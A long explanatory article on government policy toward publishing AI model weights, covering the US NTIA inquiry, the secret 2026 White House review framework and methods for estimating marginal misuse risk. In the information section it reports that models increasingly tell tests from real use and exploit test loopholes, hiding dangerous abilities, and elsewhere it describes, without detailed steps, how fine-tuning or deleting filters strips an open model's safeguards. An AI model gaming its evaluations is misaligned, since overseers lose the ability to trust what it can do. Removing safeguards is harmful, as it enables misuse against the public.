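# How governments make rules on sharing AI model weights when the evidence is disputed

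## Model weights and what changes when they are published

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how it responds to a request. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model as a service. Others post them online, where anyone can download, run and alter the model. Since 2023, governments have had to decide whether to permit, restrict or promote publishing weights, while researchers still disagree about how much harm and good it does.

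### How a model gets its weights

Most general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. A weight close to zero means that one unit hardly affects another. Training software sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts with arbitrary values, runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the target is usually the next fragment of a text. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming, but in a form that people can't simply read.

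This first long run is called pre-training. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Changing a finished model is far cheaper than training a new one. In fine-tuning, a developer alters a model's behaviour by continuing to train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This learned behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and more fine-tuning can weaken it.

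A model is one component of a product. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A company that runs such a service can add safeguards outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers. Someone who downloads only the weights does not get that filter.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 2.8 terabytes. It fits on a consumer hard drive, and anyone with a fast connection can copy it in less than a day, although training the model took a very large budget and running it takes specialised servers.

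### From closed service to open source

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of model openness. At the most closed level, a company lets no outsider use the model, as Google did with Flamingo. More often it offers the model through an app, or through a programming interface that other companies' software can call, which is how Anthropic sells Claude. OpenAI has also let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through such an interface. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, and the model counts as closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. A few developers also publish the training data and code, with or without licence conditions on their use.

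Programmers call software "open source" when it comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and redistribute it. People often apply the term to all downloadable models, but a set of weights is closer to a compiled program, which runs but does not show how it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none included the required account of the training data. Mozilla does describe one complete release, from a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

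How much the parts missing from a weights-only release matter depends on what the model is used for. James Landay, director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls such a release "open distribution". He argues that without the data, researchers cannot reproduce the work or study how a model acquired its cultural assumptions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, agree about transparency but treat risk separately. Somebody who wants to repurpose a model needs the weights but can manage without the rest. The regulatory dispute is therefore mostly about weights, even where politicians speak of open source.

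### What publication changes

After publication, nobody needs the developer's permission to use the model. A university or small company can start from a system it could not have afforded to train, and Bengio and colleagues give minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical adaptations. Users can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to another company's servers. Small models can run without a network connection, and Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use one to diagnose cassava disease by pointing a phone at a leaf. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals as well as its answers, which makes it more likely that someone will find its flaws.

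A downloaded copy also keeps working when the supplier's service stops. In 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Landay sees this as a preview of how states could use access to closed AI as a bargaining chip with one another.

Publishing a model's weights widens access, but not equally. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Many people therefore use open-weight models through a hosting company. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. A host can filter and log requests much as the developer of a closed model does, but a user who dislikes the filter can switch hosts or download the weights and run the model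 without a filter.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning it on harmful examples until it stops refusing or by deleting the code that screens its output. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They add that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens the safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. Bengio and colleagues warn that an attacker may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where the closed models' providers cannot monitor the work.

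The developer loses three powers it has over a closed service. It can no longer see what people ask the model or suspend the account of someone who misuses it. It can no longer repair the model for everyone at once. It may post a corrected version, but no user has to install it, and products built on the old version keep the flaw. It also cannot withdraw the copies. Hugging Face, the main online repository for open models, can delete a file from its site, and Bengio and colleagues think such removals stop many casual misusers. Removals do not stop a determined person who has already saved the file or finds it elsewhere.

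A licence does not restore much of this control. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. A thief could also take closed weights, and would face none of the commercial or legal pressures that restrain a developer. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

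### Who publishes models in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), which argues for more American investment, lists GLM 5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. These models trail the best closed ones by some months. Hugging Face (2026) surveyed its own platform in November. According to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), Chinese models hold most places on the popularity list, and developers have built more than 170,000 further models on Qwen alone. Alibaba's Qwen team puts that number above 300,000.

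Downloads show a similar lead. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives Hugging Face figures for six months up to August: more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. But downloads are a poor measure of how widely the most capable systems spread. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (腾讯科技, 2026), a report on Hugging Face's summer survey, models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads of models whose size is known, while models with more than 100 billion, the kind that worry governments most, account for 1%.

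Outside China, both AI developers and chip makers publish model weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. In autumn 2026, Nvidia, Meta, France's Mistral and the younger American companies Thinking Machines and Reflection all released models that attracted notice. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each posted more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of that year, more than any other organisation. They tune many of these models to their own hardware, so releasing them for free also advertises the chips. In the same seven months, most US-published models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models.

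A company whose main product is the model itself has less reason to give it away, and several Chinese developers have begun to withhold the weights of some models. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba was offering Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Tencent and Baidu already sold their flagship models this way. ChinaTalk's explanation was that Chinese developers attract far less investment than American ones and need paying customers.

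A government policy based on which companies publish their weights today may be out of date within a few months. When Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen3.8-Max in August, it promised to publish the weights a week later, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Alibaba released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November but kept the weights closed, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). The company said only that smaller versions of the series would follow (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

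### The question for governments

Once model weights are published, a government cannot recall them, because copies will exist beyond anyone's reach. It can still allow a release that it has delayed, which favours caution. But delay also deprives many people of small benefits, and they may never learn what they missed. Nobody has measured these benefits or the risks of release well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to reason from older research on open science and open-source software. They had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse, but they warned against treating its absence as evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

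### Main government turns, 2023 to 2026

Governments have changed their positions on sharing model weights several times. Özcan and colleagues trace many of these changes up to July 2025, and ChinaTalk, Stanford HAI, Mozilla and Hedlin report most of the later ones.

- **August 2023:** China's interim measures on generative AI services take effect.
- **October 2023:** US President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
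- **November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **July 2024:** The US Commerce Department advises monitoring open weights, without restricting them for now.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** The Paris summit declaration endorses open-source AI; the US and the UK do not sign.
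- **February 2025:** The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **July 2025:** The US AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models.
- **March 2026:** China approves a five-year plan outline that promotes open-source systems.
- **By August 2026:** A US Commerce Department order takes two closed Anthropic models offline.
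- **August 2026:** The date set for the EU to begin enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.
- **Summer 2026:** Washington debates a ban on open models and decides against it.
- **By September 2026:** The US Energy Department launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative.
- **September 2026:** The US and Chinese presidents meet in Washington, and the two countries agree to an AI dialogue.

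## What governments need to know and how they have tried to find out

The United States has made the fullest official attempt to gather evidence about open weights. It began with section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in which President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public and then advise him on the benefits and risks of publishing model weights, and on what policy to adopt. The task went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises presidents on communications policy.

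Section 4.2(a) required companies working on the most powerful models to give the government information that only they held: what they were training, who had the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

Both sections concerned what Biden's officials called dual-use foundation models. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

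### The 2024 inquiry

In February 2024, NTIA asked for public comment on how the risks and benefits of open weights compared with those of closed models, and whether the government should support or restrict the release of open weights. It received 332 comments and held two public events. NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in July.

NTIA concluded that the available research could not settle the question. The agency wanted to know the marginal risk of future releases, but most studies looked at models that were already public. Those studies could establish a baseline but could not measure how much risk a new release would add to it. NTIA warned that proof of a serious danger might emerge only after someone had released a model that posed it.

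NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than material already on the internet. It could not tell how much open models would help hackers, who already had free attack tools and might not bother to switch. NTIA was assessing the models of mid-2024, so its judgements are of little use for assessing those of late 2026. Biden's definition also kept NTIA from assessing models with fewer than 10 billion weights, although the agency acknowledged that many were highly capable.

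NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. A ban would also stop outside researchers from studying the models and producing the missing evidence. But a government that learns of a danger through a release can no longer prevent it. NTIA's solution was to study closed models first, assuming that open ones would match them within months or years.

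### Collect, evaluate, act

The procedure in NTIA's *Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, begins with the government collecting evidence. NTIA wanted officials to standardise model testing and, where the law allowed, to compel audits, especially of closed models more capable than any open one. It also wanted officials to set criteria for which models needed testing before their weights became public, and to publish the results as far as possible. Agencies would do their own research and fund outside work on risks, benefits and safeguards.

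Officials would then list specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators that give early warning, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings. Others would be social, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can buy materials for a weapon. For the risk that a model helps a novice make a toxin, for example, an agency could track how well the best closed models plan laboratory work and how easily buyers obtain the ingredients. It could prepare tighter checks on ingredient sales as well as limits on sharing weights.

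The second step is to compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA gave most weight to the capability gap, which it called the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before an ability has appeared in any open model. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the gap. In late 2026 the gap is still only some months. In that time officials would have to test a closed model, agree on what the results mean and put a rule into force. They would get no warning of an ability that appeared first in an open model.

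NTIA accepted training compute and the number of weights only as a rough first filter. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, it noted, beat the company's older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests, yet only the older model was large enough to meet Biden's definition. Evo, a model that works with DNA and proteins, had about 7 billion weights and otherwise seemed to fit most of the definition. NTIA therefore listed eight further factors for officials to consider:

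- the size, quality and confidentiality of the training data
- the model's design and training methods
- the range of tasks it can perform
- specific harmful uses that people have identified
- how many people and organisations use it or feel its effects
- abilities that nobody explicitly trained into it
- its results on particular tests
- the kinds of information it handles, such as text, images or genetic data

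If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would consider acting, which is the third step. NTIA reserved limits on access for cases where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The strictest limit would forbid any public access to a model. A less strict one would let companies offer the model as a hosted service but not publish the weights, or give access only to vetted researchers. The government could also require a licence before release, or order online repositories to keep restricted weights off their sites.

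NTIA thought existing export-control law might supply some of these powers and Congress could grant others, but it did not examine the legal authority in detail. It also expected constitutional challenges, because American courts might treat some weights as protected speech. It thought a rule triggered by a model's ability to escape human control would be easier to defend than one aimed at what the model expresses. How well any limit worked would also depend on other countries adopting similar ones.

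Many of the responses NTIA considered would not restrict the sharing of weights. Better email filters, for instance, can stop fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. The agency also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Its plan required more engineers, as well as social scientists, lawyers and foreign-policy specialists.

### After the order's revocation

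President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His replacement order, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, required officials to find actions taken under the old order that obstructed the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The revocation removed the legal basis for developers' duty to report under section 4.2(a). The NTIA report was advisory, so no agency had to carry out its plan.

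Testing continued under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute (CGTN, 2026) and stayed within the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Officials said they had renegotiated agreements reached under Biden, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

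CAISI's work preserves part of NTIA's first step, because tests of unreleased closed models can show what open models may soon do. But CAISI can test models before release only if the companies agree. It has no comparable agreement with Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it has to wait, like anyone else, until their weights are public.

### Who holds the information

A regulator deciding about open weights needs to know what a model can do, who uses it and for what, what harm it has caused, how people have modified it, what they could use instead, and what good it does. No single organisation has all of this information, and publishing the weights scatters much of it.

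Before a release, the developer knows the most about a model's capabilities. No federal order now requires it to report its test results, so the US government relies on voluntary agreements. Once the weights are published, testing is easier because any laboratory can examine them, but the results come too late to prevent the release. Test results may also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which can hide a dangerous ability.

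Even less information is available about users. Only the companies that host an open model have records of what people ask it, and when someone runs a copy on a private machine, nobody else has any. American hosts have no general duty to report how customers use a model. NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A regulator could therefore learn more about the use of a very large model than of one that fits on a laptop.

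Evidence of incidents is spread among victims, police forces and security companies. Some firms must report data breaches, but they need not identify the AI model an attacker used and often have no way of knowing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but developers can report only those they hear about. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies showing that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. A company can write such an analysis from the records of its own service, but a developer that only publishes weights has no such records. NTIA could say only that Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details. Counts of known incidents will therefore tend to miss misuse of open models.

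Modified copies are visible when people upload them to a site such as Hugging Face. But no law requires anyone to register one, and someone who removes a model's safeguards to commit a crime has good reason to keep the result private.

To judge what a release adds, a regulator also has to know what the alternatives can do. It can inspect search engines and other open models itself, but it depends on developers for information about the abilities of unreleased closed models. In 2024 NTIA could not establish how much more an open model would reveal about weapons than a closed model or an ordinary search. These comparisons also go out of date as new open models are released, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

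The benefits may be the hardest to trace. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays the developer nothing and has no reason to tell anyone whether the model saved its doctors time. NTIA asked officials to track benefits alongside risks, but no one is required to supply the data. Surveys can provide some of this information, as can research grants that require recipients to report results.

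Legislators could fill some of these gaps by requiring tests before release or reports from hosting companies. But no one keeps records of private use, so even a government with every power on NTIA's list would know little about it.

### The unpublished framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump had classified the tests of a model's hacking abilities and the threshold for deciding which models the framework covers, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

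The US government now has something like the indicators and thresholds that NTIA recommended, at least for cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot assess them. They also do not seem to apply to open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it leaves those models out.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's unpublished framework for evaluating AI models, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms joined a meeting about it on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview largely excluded open-source developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.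 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was one of the lead signatories. The group was politically broad and included both Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, as Gold (2026) noted in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The signatories wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details, but accepted that officials might withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

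The signatories mainly argued that the government would see powerful models first and could restrict the public's access to them, so the public should know how it makes those decisions. They added that members of Congress needed to read the framework because they were writing their own AI legislation. They also warned that showing it only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could let big firms shape the rules in their own favour.

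There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. That reason does not justify concealing who the reviewers are or whether an open-weight developer may take part. The secrecy also affects other governments. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stopped American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a body such as the UK's AISI would lose early access to the models most likely to show what open models will be able to do next.

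Critics have also tried to obtain the text through Congress and the courts. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators had asked officials about the industry's influence on it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One of the exemptions the office cited for that document applies only to classified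 information, which implies that the government now considers at least part of the framework classified.

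## Estimating the risk a release adds

Officials need an estimate of marginal risk to apply NTIA's test for limiting access to a model. Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Fraud, hacking and most other harms that worry governments existed before open models, so counting them after a release does not show how many the release caused.

The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. An analyst estimates this harm with and without the new model, and the difference is the added risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the result as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be a much greater loss than 5% more deaths from sharks.

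### The six-step method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method that much of the later work on marginal risk starts from. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models. They adapted the method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

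1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and in what way.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how common and how damaging this misuse is without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal (such as criminal penalties), and judge how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds nothing, and one whose output existing defences already stop adds little.
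5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against these steps, one for each type of misuse commonly associated with open models. Six were incomplete. A study of personalised scam emails had not examined how well email services and operating systems already block them. One on pandemic viruses had not compared a model's help with what anyone can find online. Another showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably the larger expense. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse images covered every step. It found that these images had made up under 1% of the abuse material on the forums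 it examined, and that most came from Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

An incomplete study does not prove that a release was harmless. Kapoor and colleagues say only that the six studies, taken alone, do not show that open models increased the risk. A government still has to decide what to assume when nobody has done the full analysis. The method also leaves out the benefits of a release and cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of yet.

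### A worked example: finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves, and one was the use of models to search software for security flaws. The threat is that an attacker, whether a lone hacker, a small group or a state, could automate the search.

The existing risk was considerable. Attackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual input until it malfunctions, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can be broken into. They also have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. They also pay outsiders to report flaws, and they build systems in layers so that a single flaw does not expose everything.

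For the fourth step, the researchers looked for attackers who had successfully used open models in this way and found none. They also gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently disclosed flaw, and both models spotted it. A closed model's provider can watch for misuse, but a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's owner.

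Defence also looked feasible. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzing tool check more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The analysis assumed that defenders would still have better tools and would pay to use them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. On that basis, the marginal risk was low.

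That assessment dates from February 2024, and its last three steps would now need redoing. AI agents can find flaws that nobody knew about, according to Bengio and colleagues, who also report that Google's Big Sleep agent helped to stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities. If an open model reaches the same level, defenders will no longer have the better tools, and the low estimate of risk depended on their having them.

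In the second case, fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues instead judged the marginal risk considerable, with real victims already on record. People had made such images for years with Photoshop and simpler AI tools, but open image models made it easy for someone with no skill to make them of anyone they chose. These models can run on a phone, which makes it hard to stop people using them.

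### Choosing the baseline

The estimated added risk depends heavily on what attackers are assumed to have without the release. In an invented example, an attempt to break into a company's network succeeds 2% of the time if the attacker has only web search and ordinary hacking tools, 5% with access to closed models, 6% with open models already published, and 7% with a new open model. The new release adds 5 percentage points compared with web search and ordinary tools, 2 compared with closed models, and 1 compared with the open models already published.

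Each of these answers is valid, but for a different decision. The web-search baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, which helps a government decide how much to spend on defence. The comparison with closed models helps officials choose between letting a company publish its weights and making it offer the same model as a hosted service. They also have to check how well the hosted model's safeguards work, because users sometimes get round those too. To predict what blocking this release would achieve, officials need the baseline that includes open models already in circulation.

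Real test results can differ just as widely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only web search. But in OpenAI's tests on a different set of biology problems, its open model gpt-oss-120b did about as well as the leading open models of the time and only slightly worse than one of the company's best closed models.

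*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that must hold for a new model to add no risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from models already public: attackers know about the existing model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both together. The last is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. The risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, also depends on the number of users, so a second risky model can add to the harm even if it is no more capable than the first.

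Developers do not agree on a baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's policy explicitly counts open-weight models that are already available. Amazon's refers to public research and existing tools such as internet search, and it is unclear whether these include other models. One company could therefore report a low marginal risk for a model that another would consider dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, recommends that developers at least say whether their baseline includes modern AI.

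### How small additions accumulate

If the baseline includes every published model, each release raises it. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 2% a year, and ten open models are released in turn, each adding 0.5 percentage points. (These numbers are invented too.) Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.5 points, but after the tenth release the yearly chance is 7%. If it stayed there for a decade, the chance of at least one serious incident would be about 52%, compared with 18% at the original rate.

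Real increases in risk would be less regular. A second model with the same abilities as the first may add almost nothing, while two models with different strengths may add more together than the sum of what each would add alone. The order of releases also matters, because whoever publishes first appears to add the most.

Marginal risk can make a very dangerous project look modest if others are equally dangerous. If three developers each run an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, the third raises the total only from 75% to 87.5%, and the same is true of each of the three. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against using the concept at all because it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The post is right that a small marginal risk does not make the total acceptable, but it goes too far in rejecting the concept, since a government still needs to know what a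 particular restriction would change. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

A release can also change what other companies do. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's protections stay stronger than the other developer's. If a new open model led closed developers to weaken their safeguards, a full estimate of its marginal risk would have to include that effect, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

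There are three main ways to stop small increases from going unnoticed.

The simplest option is to fix the baseline at a date, for instance by comparing every model with the technology of 2023. In the ten-release example, the tenth developer would then report an increase of 5 points instead of 0.5. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports a similar approach. It accepts internet search as a baseline but rejects comparison with every available model, because some of those models lack adequate safeguards. A fixed baseline, however, holds the tenth developer responsible for the risk added by the other nine. Blocking its model would lower the yearly chance only from 7% to 6.5%, and the public would lose all the model's benefits. The comparison also gets harder to run as AI spreads into search engines and office software, because testers will struggle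 to find people who work without it.

Governments could instead set a limit on total risk. With a limit of 5%, the first six releases in the example would go ahead and the seventh would not, although it adds no more risk than the first. Officials would have to decide who gets the remaining allowance, and developers abroad could use it up without asking. Total risk is also harder to measure than a difference in risk, as Williams and colleagues point out, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. If officials underestimated total risk, they could not get back under the limit by withdrawing models.

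The third way is to count improved defences. If better software repair and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA took 3 percentage points off the yearly chance, ten releases would leave it at 4% instead of 7%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-model developer Z.ai, includes this approach in its advice to developers. It treats a release as unacceptable when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year but not another, or in one country but not another, even though the weights will reach both countries.

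Someone other than the model's developer often has to pay for defences. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most defences work against AI-assisted attacks, and they note that a tool for finding flaws can also help attackers. A regulator that includes unbuilt or untested defences in its estimate will underestimate the risk.

The first and third approaches can be combined. A regulator could limit the baseline to AI models available by a set date but update the defences each year. The estimated risk added by a release would then fall when society's defences improved, but not when a competitor released a dangerous model.

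### Who the attacker is

The size of the increase also depends on who uses the model. Information that would greatly help a beginner may add nothing to what an expert already knows. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang looked at how twelve AI developers described attackers in their safety policies. Many used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and several described no attacker at all. Magic, a small American company, gave the most specific description, of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The open-weight developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had published almost nothing on the subject.

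If two laboratories assume different attackers, their estimates of marginal risk are not comparable, even if both use the same baseline. Zhang therefore proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into a chatbot | Does what experts thought impossible | A standard vocabulary for cyber threats |
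| Knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | Theories of how people acquire expertise |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Theories of how terrorist groups work |
| Equipment | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities | Cybersecurity theory |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Costs of past attacks and current prices |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | Records of past plots and intrusions |

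Zhang works through two examples. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has several months and less than $1,000. This person already knows the science, so a model's answers to factual questions matter less than its help with planning. The other is a criminal gang of five with up to $1 million, decent technical skills and less than a week, but little knowledge of its target. For the gang, the main danger is that a model supplies the missing knowledge. Because the two would need different help from a model, a test designed for one would be a poor guide to the risk from the other.

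The tiers are not easy to apply, even for their author. He puts the researcher in the second tier of AI skill, which means being able to run a model on one's own machines, but describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The difference matters for open weights because a person who can use only a chatbot cannot remove a model's safeguards, and has to rely on a hosting company or on a version that somebody else has altered.

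The added risk in the software-flaw example also depends on these attributes. A novice with a laptop cannot run the largest open models. A state intelligence agency can, but it already has experts and tools, so a new model may add little. The risk may increase most for groups in between, which can afford the hardware but lack the expertise. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because of the computing and skill required. But they warn against assessing each group separately. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then run it without special skill.

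### What is measured and what is guessed

The best-measured input to a risk estimate is how much a model helps people with a test task. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group access to the model, withhold it from a similar group and compare the results. The difference measures the model's effect only for those participants, on that task and in the time allowed.

Past attacks provide some further data. Zhang's data on money come mainly from a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. His data on time come from a collection of 1,360 American terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable dates, and from a security company's figures for how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. Those figures leave out the time intruders spend preparing. Zhang calls his top tier for money preliminary because data on the most expensive operations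 are so sparse.

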